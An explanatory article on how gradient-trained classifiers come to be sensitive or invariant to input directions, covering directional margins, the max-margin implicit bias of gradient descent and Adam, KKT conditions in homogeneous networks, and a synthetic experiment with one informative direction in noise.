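# How gradient-trained neural networks choose the features they respond to, and how the training set shapes their decision boundaries

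## Decision boundaries, margins and informative directions

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers choose an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), collect a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and adjust the network's parameters, or weights, until its outputs match the labels. Modern networks have so many weights that many settings fit the same training set perfectly, and the resulting classifiers classify other inputs differently. One may respond to the shape of an object, another to its texture or the background behind it. The classifier that training produces affects both accuracy on new data and how small a change to an input can change the predicted class.

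An input made of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a pattern of change, such as brightening every pixel equally, or brightening one corner while darkening another. A feature is any function of the input that helps predict the label. In the simplest cases, a feature is a single coordinate, so each feature corresponds to one direction.

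### Scores, loss and the boundary

The last layer of the network gives one number for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. These scores are the logits, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. To train the network, engineers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for an input x with correct class y is

L(x, y) = −log [ exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x) ].

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the network's probability for the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct logit is far above the others and grows without limit as it falls further below them. If two classes have logits 2 and 0 and the first is correct, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 reduces the loss to 0.02 without changing the decision.

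Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little way against it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, and neither method specifies which shapes, textures or directions the network should respond to.

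The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between two classes. With only two classes, the difference of the logits, f = f₁ − f₂, is zero on the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Two classifiers can agree on every training example and still have quite different boundaries between the examples. Whatever makes a learning method prefer one of them is its inductive bias. The architecture and any explicit penalty on the weights contribute to this bias, and the part that comes from the optimisation method is called the implicit bias. The best-known case of implicit bias is a theorem that gradient descent on linear classifiers approaches the widest possible separation of the two classes. Deep networks have no such guarantee in input space.

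### Distance to the boundary, overall and along a direction

The margin of an input is its Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, list three uses of the term: the gap between output scores, the distance in input space, and the distance in a hidden layer's representation. The gap between scores is a poor measure of the distance in input space, because doubling all the logits doubles the gap without moving the boundary.

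A directional margin is the distance to the boundary when the input may move only along a given direction, or only within a given subspace S (all the combinations of a few chosen directions). For a two-class linear score f(x) = w·x it has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Move the input by δ, where δ lies in S. The input reaches the boundary when w·(x + δ) = 0, that is, when w·δ = −w·x. Now split w into its projection onto S, written P_S w, and a remainder perpendicular to S. The remainder adds nothing to w·δ, so the condition becomes (P_S w)·δ = −w·x. The shortest δ that satisfies it runs parallel to P_S w, and its length is

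directional margin in S = |w·x| / ‖P_S w‖.

If S is the whole space, the projection of w onto S is w itself, and the formula gives the ordinary margin, |w·x| / ‖w‖. If S is perpendicular to w, the projection is zero and the distance is infinite, because no movement within S changes the decision.

If w = (3, 1) and x = (3, 1), the score w · x is 10. The distance from x to the boundary, where the score is zero, is 10/3 ≈ 3.33 along the first axis and 10/1 = 10 along the second. These moves end at (−1/3, 1) and (3, −9). If x can move in any direction, the shortest distance is 10/√10 ≈ 3.16.

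The numerator is the same for every choice of S, so the margins differ only because of w. A weight three times as large gives a directional margin a third as long. A small directional margin means the classifier is highly sensitive to that direction, because a small move along it changes the decision. If only a very large move changes the decision, the classifier is approximately invariant to the direction. In the example, the second axis has little effect on the overall margin, which is 3.16, compared with 3.33 along the first axis alone. For perpendicular axes, the inverse square of the overall margin is the sum of the inverse squares of the directional margins (1/3.16² = 1/3.33² + 1/10²), so one short directional margin makes the overall margin short, however long the others are.

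How well margins predict performance on new data can depend on the directions in which they are measured. Mouton and colleagues used a public benchmark of 550 trained image classifiers to test whether networks with larger margins do better on new data. Ordinary input margins did not predict this for most of the benchmark's tasks. Margins measured only within the few directions along which the training images vary most, between three and eight per dataset, predicted it well. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the benchmark's own score, averaged over tasks, rose from 4.08 with input margins to 17.58 with these restricted margins, using the same approximation for both. The procedure chooses directions without using labels, so it relies on the assumption that the directions with the most variation are also the useful ones. However, data can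 vary a great deal in ways unrelated to the label.

### What "discriminative" can mean

Researchers often describe networks as sensitive to the discriminative directions of their data and invariant to the rest. They use "discriminative" in three senses, and whether the description is true depends on which one is meant.

Whether a direction carries information about the label depends on the data, regardless of which network is later trained on them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the strength of this information predictivity. In their synthetic data, the labels are −1 and +1, and a feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A predictivity of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the sign always matches.

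Whether a particular kind of network could use that information is a separate question. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can't extract any of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of the information that a restricted set of models can extract. Under this measure, unlike the classical definition, computation can create usable information, for instance by decrypting the message.

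Image networks have a milder version of the same problem. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built a family of datasets in which each input is x = εyv plus noise, where y is the label (−1 or +1), v is a single direction, ε is the size of the signal, and the noise is perpendicular to v. A flat boundary perpendicular to v separates the classes perfectly in every dataset. They trained several convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images, on 10,000 examples with a noise level three times the signal. Nearly all the networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly. On new examples they did well for some choices of v and badly for others, and logistic regression, a plain linear model, beat them. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) later used a linear approximation to the network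 to support the idea that each architecture has preferred directions. So "could exploit" is best read as a claim about whether training produces a network that uses the direction. This can be tested by training the architecture on data whose only label information lies along that direction and measuring how well it does on new examples.

Finally, a trained network may actually use the direction. This is a property of one classifier, and a directional margin measures it. Hermann and colleagues call it reliance, and they found that a network can rely on the less predictive of two features if that feature is easier to extract from the input.

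*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can have large margins even along directions that carry information about the class. Networks trained on MNIST, a classic set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, had large margins along high-frequency directions, meaning fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. When the group removed the low frequencies and trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on what was left, it classified 98.71% of new digits correctly after the same filtering. The high frequencies therefore contain information about the digit, which networks trained on the unaltered images mostly did not use.

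Much of the dispute over what networks respond to comes from confusing these senses. The central claim of *Hold me tight!* is that networks create boundaries only where they identify discriminative features in the training data. If "discriminative" means "exploited by the network", the claim is close to a tautology, because we judge whether a network exploits a direction by whether it is sensitive to it. If it means "carrying label information", the claim is testable, and a network with a small margin along pure noise would count against it. The converse, that networks are sensitive to every informative direction, is a separate claim, to which the digits are a counterexample. It is safest to call an input direction "discriminative" when the training data carry information about the label along it, and to use "sensitive" and "invariant" to describe the network.

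### Measuring directional margins in a deep network

The boundary of a deep network is curved and has no convenient formula, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, regard an exact search for its nearest points as infeasible. Researchers instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision and take its length as the margin. A perturbation of this kind is adversarial, and adversarial training, a common defence, trains the network on such perturbed inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their search out of the linear formula above, applied again and again. Restricting it to a subspace S takes one extra operation, the projection in the second step:

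1. At the current point, compute the gap between the score of the original class and the score of each rival class, together with the gradient of that gap with respect to the input.
2. Project each gradient onto S.
3. Divide each gap by the length of its projected gradient. If the network were linear, this would be the distance within S at which the rival class draws level. Pick the rival with the shortest distance.
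4. Move towards that estimated boundary, staying within S, and start again from the new point. Once the decision changes, or the estimate settles on the boundary, the total displacement is the directional margin.

Mouton and colleagues take only a quarter of each step and keep the input within the range of values found in the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, in *Hold me tight!*, impose no such range because they want only the distance to the boundary, and the end point need not be a possible image. They preferred DeepFool to attacks that fix the size of the perturbation beforehand, which do not measure a distance, and to more elaborate searches, which need far more computation and generally find very similar perturbations.

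The result is still an approximation, because DeepFool is greedy and, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge, may miss the smallest perturbation. They compared search methods on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the size of the image, was 0.20 with DeepFool, 0.25 with an earlier optimisation method and 1.0 with a quick one-step method. The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the search. Measured margins are upper bounds, because a point found across the boundary shows only that the boundary is at least that close. A small measured margin is therefore solid evidence of sensitivity, but a large one may reflect either invariance or a search that missed a closer point.

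The measurement is also local to the chosen inputs, so researchers usually report the median or the spread over many of them. Measuring the distance to the boundary along a set of axes also doesn't establish how far away it is in the directions between them. For each of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Paiton and colleagues found a series of perpendicular directions with nearby boundaries, then probed random directions in between. The distance mostly changed smoothly, but in some cases the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them.

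Subspaces have to be chosen deliberately, because the distance to the boundary within a random subspace depends mainly on the subspace's dimension and the overall margin. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed this in *Robustness of classifiers*. The projection of a fixed vector of length 1 onto a random subspace of dimension S in a space of dimension D has a squared length of about S/D. By the linear formula, the distance to the boundary within the subspace is therefore about √(D/S) times the overall margin. (*Hold me tight!* prints the inverse of this factor.) The proof gives bounds that hold with high probability and tighten as S grows, and it extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four image networks, with subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

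Suppose a linear classifier in 100 dimensions uses a single direction, along which an input has margin 1. The margin is infinite in any subspace perpendicular to that direction, but typically about 2 in a random 25-dimensional subspace, because a random subspace partly overlaps the direction. The contrast between 1 and infinity therefore disappears when margins are measured in random subspaces. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their MNIST and CIFAR-10 measurements with random subspaces, they also found margins of similar size.

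One therefore needs a good idea of which directions are informative before measuring anything, and nobody has a list of them for ordinary photographs. Even a clear difference in margin between directions has several possible explanations. A network might be sensitive to low frequencies because they carry the label information, because its architecture favours them, or because the training algorithm does. *Hold me tight!* argues that only artificial changes to the data can establish the role of the features. With synthetic data, the experimenter can put the label information along a known direction, fill the others with noise, and compare the measured margins with the truth. With real images, the experimenter can remove information or move it elsewhere, train the same architecture in the same way, and see whether the margins follow. If they do, the data caused the change, at least for that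 architecture. Another architecture might respond differently to the same change, just as logistic regression and the convolutional networks responded differently to data with a single informative direction.

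## What gradient descent selects when many classifiers fit the data

Logistic regression is the simplest and best understood setting in which many classifiers fit the same data. With two classes labeled y = −1 and y = +1, the model predicts the sign of a linear score w·x, and the cross-entropy loss reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If the training set is linearly separable, some w classifies every example correctly (y w·x > 0), and so do many nearby vectors with different boundaries.

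### From one training step to the widest margin

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient descent step:

w ← w + η Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong label of example i. Each step therefore adds every training input to w, multiplied by the sign of its label and scaled in proportion to pᵢ, so inputs that the model fits poorly contribute more. These steps never change w along a direction perpendicular to every training input, so a classifier that starts from w = 0 stays exactly invariant to that direction.

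If some vector w* separates the data, the weights never converge. The dot product of w* with the sum in the update is Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ w*·xᵢ, and every term is positive, so the update is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if every pᵢ shrinks towards zero, which requires the scores, and therefore the weights, to grow without limit.

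As w grows, the worst-fitted examples count for more and more relative to the others, because pᵢ is close to exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) when yᵢ w·xᵢ is large. If w has length r and direction u, and two examples have y u·x equal to 1 and 1.5, the first counts e^(0.5r) times as much as the second. That is 2.7 times as much when r = 2 and about 22,000 times as much when r = 20.

A dataset of two examples, (1, 1) and (10, 0), both labeled +1, shows the effect on the boundary. At w = 0 the model fits them equally badly, so the first step points along their sum, (11, 1), close to the direction of the large input. That input's score soon becomes so high that it contributes almost nothing to the updates. From then on, each step adds nearly equal amounts to both weights. With very small steps, the first weight stays about 0.3 larger than the second as both grow, so the direction tends to (1, 1), as it would without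 the large input.

In general, the limiting direction is a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the training examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors. This is the optimality condition for the hard-margin support vector machine, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The problem is convex, so any w that meets the condition is the solution. An input's distance to a linear boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, so the shortest w that satisfies these constraints also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

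Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this argument into a theorem. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any constant step size below a limit set by the data and the loss,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps, ŵ is the max-margin solution, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss is, and a version for several classes with cross-entropy holds for almost every separable dataset. The theorem concerns boundaries through the origin. If an engineer adds a constant term as an extra input coordinate, gradient descent keeps that term small along with the other weights, and the limit differs slightly from the standard support vector machine.

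The logarithm arises because late in training each step lengthens w by an amount proportional to e^(−r), where r is the score of the nearest examples. So e^r grows by a roughly constant amount per step, r grows like log t, and the loss, which is about e^(−r), falls like 1/t. The remainder stays the same size while the main term grows, so the error in the direction of w shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

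One effect of slow convergence is that the loss on held-out data can rise while the error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on the weights. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. For linear classifiers, the theorem explains this exactly. If the max-margin classifier gets a held-out example wrong, growing weights push its score further in the wrong direction, so the loss on that example increases like log t even as the boundary improves. The theorem doesn't cover the deep network, but the pattern is the same. An engineer who stops training when the held-out loss starts to rise may therefore stop too early.

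*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) sets out the usual argument for why this helps accuracy, which combines the theorem with classical bounds showing that linear classifiers with large margins do well on new data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same limit holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. It also showed that, with the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes speeds up convergence from 1/log t to log t/√t.

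### The optimiser is part of the bias

Suppose every training input is y·(3, 1), where y is the label. Both coordinates always have the sign of the label, so either one predicts it perfectly. If w starts at zero, gradient descent only adds multiples of (3, 1) to it, so w stays proportional to (3, 1). The boundary is therefore the same as in the earlier example of directional margins, and the classifier is three times as sensitive to the larger feature, although the two features are equally informative.

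Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On these data it gives w proportional to (1, 1), and the boundary is 4 away along each axis. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and gives w proportional to (1, 0). All three classifiers fit the training set perfectly.

These methods are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given size. They differ in how they measure step size.

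| Method | Size of a step | Limit of w | Distance along axis 1 | Distance along axis 2 | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Sign descent | Largest single change | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute changes | (1, 0) | 3 | infinite | 3 |

Each method maximises the smallest training score for weights of a fixed size, where size is measured in the same way as the method's steps. If the largest weight must be 1, then (1, 1) scores 4 on the input (3, 1), while gradient descent's solution, rescaled to (1, 1/3), scores 3.33. If the Euclidean length must be 1, gradient descent's solution scores highest, which is why it has the largest overall margin in the table. Sign descent's solution also depends on the choice of coordinate axes. After a rotation that puts all the inputs on the first axis,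 sign descent from zero uses only that axis and finds the same boundary as gradient descent.

The difference matters in practice because Adam, a very widely used optimiser, behaves much like sign descent for most of a typical run. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by −η m / (√v + ε). The constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸ in the PyTorch library. If m stays close to the current gradient g and v stays close to g², the step is close to −η g / (|g| + ε). When |g| is much larger than ε, the step size is about η regardless of the size of the gradient. When |g| is much smaller than ε, the step is about −ηg/ε, which is ordinary gradient descent with a very large step size.

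In the example, the gradients of the two weights are 3p and p in size, where p is the probability given to the wrong label. At p = 0.01 the two steps are practically equal. At p = 10⁻¹⁰ they are 0.029η and 0.0099η, close to the 3:1 ratio of gradient descent. The shift from equal steps towards this ratio happens when p is near 10⁻⁸ and w is about (4.65, 4.65), which takes roughly 5,000 steps under the simplified rule with a constant η of 0.001. The weights then reach a ratio of even 2:1 only at about (18.6, 9.3), where the loss is around 10⁻²⁸. Getting that far takes about 10²² steps under the same rule, more than anyone trains for, so in practice the solution has direction (1, 1).

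Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the Euclidean max-margin solution after two million epochs on a small dataset, and theoretical work between 2024 and 2026 explained why. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, report that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Adam with ε = 0 maximises the margin for a fixed largest weight on separable two-class data, whereas an earlier analysis with a non-negligible ε had found the Euclidean margin. A 2024 study of AdamW, a variant with a separate penalty on the weights, also found a bias tied to the largest weight. Fan and colleagues extended the ε = 0 result to any number of classes, using a step size that decreases over time, and showed that the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like 1/t^(1/3), much faster than 1/log t. In their experiments with a positive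 ε, Adam first approached the largest-weight solution and later drifted towards the Euclidean one, which reconciles the earlier results.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long each phase lasts as ε becomes small. They studied Adam on the full training set with step sizes that decrease like 1/t^a. For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates switch to the gradient-like form after a time that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and at the switch the classifier still nearly maximises the margin for a fixed largest weight. Reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than any such max-margin classifier attains takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, this second time is exponential in a power of 1/ε. It is so long because, as in the example, the weight vector is already long at the switch, and turning it requires a large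 movement when the gradients have almost vanished. The late turn can raise or lower accuracy on new inputs, depending on the data.

Spectral descent has a related bias. With several classes, the weights of a linear classifier form a matrix. Spectral descent splits the gradient matrix into perpendicular patterns of different strengths (its singular value decomposition) and makes all the strengths equal before taking the step. Because these patterns come from the gradient, the method doesn't depend on the coordinate axes, unlike sign descent, which evens out the coordinates. Fan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, spectral descent maximises the margin for a fixed spectral norm, which is the most the weight matrix can stretch any input. They list Muon, a newer optimiser for deep networks, among the practical variants of spectral descent, but it is a conjecture that the result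 extends to Muon on the hidden layers of a deep network.

### Homogeneous networks

A deep network has no single vector w, but many deep networks share the property that the linear argument relies on. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters θ by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional networks are homogeneous if they use the ReLU function, max(0, z), and have no skip connections and no bias terms beyond the first layer. Rescaling θ in such a network changes the size of the scores but not the decision boundary, which depends only on the direction of θ.

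Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, carried the max-margin result over to this class. Their starting condition is a small training loss. With the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), the average over the n training examples must fall below 1/n; with the logistic loss it must fall below (ln 2)/n. A single misclassified example would exceed that amount by itself, so the condition guarantees that the network classifies the whole training set correctly. From that moment on, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) drives the loss to zero and the length of θ to infinity, and the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of this problem:

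minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Here they require that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

and that λᵢ is zero unless example i scores exactly 1. Such examples are on the margin, in the sense that no training example scores lower.

The proof tracks the smallest training score divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li call this the normalised margin, but "normalised score" is clearer here because it measures scores, not distances. They replace it with a smooth approximation and split the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Lengthening never reduces the smoothed score, and turning always increases it. Because the score has an upper limit, the turning must eventually become small relative to the lengthening, so the weights pass through points where the update is nearly parallel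 to θ. The update is a positive combination of the terms yᵢ ∇_θ f(θ; xᵢ), dominated by the lowest-scoring examples, as in logistic regression. Setting θ parallel to this update gives the KKT equation. Lyu and Li did not rule out that the direction might keep circling among several such points. Ji and Telgarsky did, by showing that the direction travels only a finite distance.

For ReLU networks, the theorem applies only with infinitely small steps, because Lyu and Li's version for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth activation functions. According to Fan and colleagues, Tsilivis and colleagues showed in 2024 that steepest descent under a different norm leads homogeneous networks to KKT points of a correspondingly different margin problem.

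### Hidden neurons as sums of training inputs

The KKT equation becomes concrete in a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x), where vⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is aⱼx if the neuron is active on x (vⱼ·x > 0) and zero if it is not. Substituting this into the equation gives

vⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the margin examples on which neuron j is active.

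Every hidden neuron is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. If the neuron's output weight is positive, the sum adds examples of the positive class and subtracts examples of the negative class. If the output weight is negative, the signs are reversed. The training inputs thus make up the hidden weights that shape the decision boundary. The same reasoning applies to the first layer of a deeper fully connected network.

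The limiting network's output depends on x only through the vectors vⱼ, which lie in the space spanned by the margin examples. The network is therefore exactly invariant to changes in x along any direction perpendicular to all of these examples. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images responds only to changes within a subspace of at most 500 dimensions, out of the 3,072 in the input space. The equation does not guarantee invariance to any direction within that subspace, because each training image adds its noise to the sum along with its informative features.

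Even without the theorem, vⱼ always equals its initial value plus a combination of training inputs, because each training step changes it by such a combination. The theorem shows that in the limit the initial weights no longer matter, only margin examples count, and each contributes with the sign of its label.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels +, − and +, so no single threshold separates the classes. The network is f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g. The max-margin solution is proportional to w = 2, b = 0, g = −1, which gives f(x) = 2|x| − 1. The label times the output is then 1 at all three training points, and the decision boundary lies at −½ and ½, halfway between the classes.

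If the final weights are a sum built from training examples, it should be possible to work backwards from the weights to the examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this for a trained two-class network in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They treated the weights as known and the inputs xᵢ and coefficients λᵢ as unknown. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the unknowns until the two sides of the KKT equation agreed as closely as possible, penalizing negative coefficients and pixel values outside the permitted range. They needed only an upper bound on the size of the training set, since surplus candidates can have a coefficient of zero.

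On a toy dataset of 20 points on a circle, the method recovered every point up to some noise. Haim and colleagues then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to separate odd from even MNIST digits or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 500 training images for each task. The MNIST network classified 88.0% of new images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 77.6%. They reconstructed recognisable training images from each network and published the best 45 next to their nearest matches in the training set. The CIFAR-10 network has about four million weights, each supplying one equation, while 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values, so in principle there is enough information to reconstruct the images. Only examples on the margin should be recoverable, since the others have a coefficient of zero.

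This is good evidence that the KKT equation approximately describes networks after a finite amount of training. Training guarantees only that the weights are a sum of gradients collected along the way, but the reconstruction would fail if gradients at the final weights could not reproduce those weights. The conditions were favourable, though, because Haim and colleagues trained for a million epochs, until the loss was below 10⁻⁶, and started the first layer from weights about 10⁻⁴ in size, so that little of the starting point remained. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to several classes and to datasets ten times as large. It also reports that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every step, allows reconstruction from networks with ordinary starting weights. Weight decay steadily erases those starting weights,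 which would explain the result.

### Where the guarantees run out

The margin problem for networks minimises the length of the parameter vector, which is not the same as maximising distance in input space. Suppose the worked example keeps its inputs y·(3, 1) and linear score, but each weight is now a product of two parameters, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂. The network can still represent the same classifiers. A weight of size |w| adds at least 2|w| to the squared parameter length, and it adds exactly that when both factors have size √|w|. Minimising parameter length therefore means minimising |w₁| + |w₂|, and the solution is w proportional to (1, 0). Gradient flow now tends to ignore the second feature, as coordinate descent did, and the overall margin is 3 instead of 3.16.

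The same network has a second KKT point, at w proportional to (0, 1), which uses only the smaller feature. The nearest boundary is then at distance 1, and the squared parameter length is three times as large, so this point is far from optimal. Gradient flow reaches it only if u₁ and v₁ cancel exactly at the start, so it is harmless here. In larger networks, poor KKT points are harder to rule out, and for some clustered datasets the boundary is very close to the training inputs. Lyu and Li note that for deep networks the KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent fails to reach the best normalised score.

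The normalised score is still related to distance. Dividing a network's score by the most it can change per unit of movement in the input gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and for fully connected ReLU networks the normalised score is itself such a bound. The bound can be very loose. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments with convolutional networks, the normalised score was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. A schedule that enlarged the steps as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012, with losses below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Lyu and Li still measured clear gains in distance to the boundary from longer training, on both training and test images.

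The most practical limitation is that real training stops long before the limit the theorems describe. With 50,000 training images, the theorem requires the average logistic loss to fall below 0.000014. The loss of Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was still above that figure after 4,000 epochs, long after the network had fitted every training image. The theorems therefore don't establish what the boundary looks like when engineers stop training.

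In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) observed that the weight vector w of a linear classifier turns most of the way towards the max-margin direction early in training, while its length is still growing slowly. He proved for the exponential loss that the two directions roughly align far sooner than the 1/log t rate suggests. With inputs scaled to length at most 1 and a best possible margin of γ, the proof typically guarantees a cosine of only about √γ between them, which is an angle of 60 degrees if γ is 0.25. That is substantial agreement in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but w can still put considerable weight on other directions.

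In networks with a hidden layer, the early phase of training can determine which neurons form. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient flow from extremely small starting weights on mutually perpendicular training inputs. The loss stays flat for long periods and then drops abruptly, and at each drop one new neuron grows from almost nothing. While it is still tiny, the neuron turns towards a label-weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it and that the network has not yet fitted. So neurons are sums of training inputs early in training too, but the sums are over unfitted examples rather than margin examples. The final squared length of the parameter vector is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, although the network usually misses the exact minimum unless it is enormously wide. The theorem covers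 squared loss with numerical targets, so it suggests but doesn't prove how networks trained on cross-entropy behave.

Theory and practice also differ in step size. Engineers often use steps so large that the loss goes up and down instead of falling steadily, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that logistic regression on separable data still converges to the max-margin direction with any constant step size, again at a rate of 1/log t. The three-point network of Nguyen and colleagues is a rare case in which such a result covers a ReLU network on data that no linear classifier can separate. As long as |w| stays larger than |b|, gradient descent converges to the same solution, 2|x| − 1, whether the steps are large and constant or grow without limit. But if b falls to −|w| or below, both hidden neurons are inactive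 on all three training points. Their gradients are then zero, so no later step can reactivate them, and the total loss stays at or above 1.91.

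## One informative direction hidden in noise

In *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset with one informative direction and noise in all the others, to test whether a deep network creates a boundary only across that direction. They drew 10,000 labels y, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and paired each with a point in 100 dimensions. The point's first coordinate was εy, with ε = 5, so it determined the label. The other 99 were independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1. They then randomly rotated the whole dataset, which spread the informative direction, u₁, over all 100 input coordinates, so a network could not find it by favouring single coordinates.

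They trained a fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of 500 units, using stochastic gradient descent for 500 epochs and no explicit penalty on the weights. The network classified all new points correctly. They then measured the directional margins of 1,000 points in four subspaces and repeated the experiment with logistic regression. The table gives the median margin in each subspace, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

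| Subspace | Dimensions | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative direction u₁ | 1 | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| All noise directions | 99 | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| Random, within the noise | 3 | 102.0 (30.7–229.5) | 193.0 (185.0–201.2) |
| Random, unrestricted | 3 | 27.90 (17.2–80.6) | 12.1 (11.6–12.6) |

Both classifiers are far more sensitive to u₁ than to the noise. The median margin within the noise is 15 times the margin along u₁ for logistic regression, but only 5 times for the deep network. The deep network is therefore only approximately invariant to the noise, and it is less invariant than the linear model.

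A typical noise vector in this dataset has length √99, about 10. Even in the most damaging direction, moving a typical point across the deep network's boundary through noise alone takes a change longer than the point's entire noise vector. For one point in twenty, a change half that long is enough. The network still makes no errors on new points, because random noise spreads over 99 directions and rarely lines up with the most damaging one, so perfect accuracy doesn't rule out sensitivity to noise.

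The percentiles also show that the deep network's boundary is not flat. In a linear classifier, switching to another subspace multiplies every point's margin by the same factor, so the proportional spread of margins stays the same. In the logistic regression column, the 5th percentile is 4% below the median in every row. For the deep network, it is 30% below the median along u₁ and 61% below it within the noise. The last row also suggests a curved boundary. If the boundary were flat, a random 3-dimensional subspace should have a margin of about √(100/3) × 2.5, or 14. Logistic regression comes close to this, but the deep network's margin is twice as large. Either its boundary bends away at such distances or the search missed closer points.

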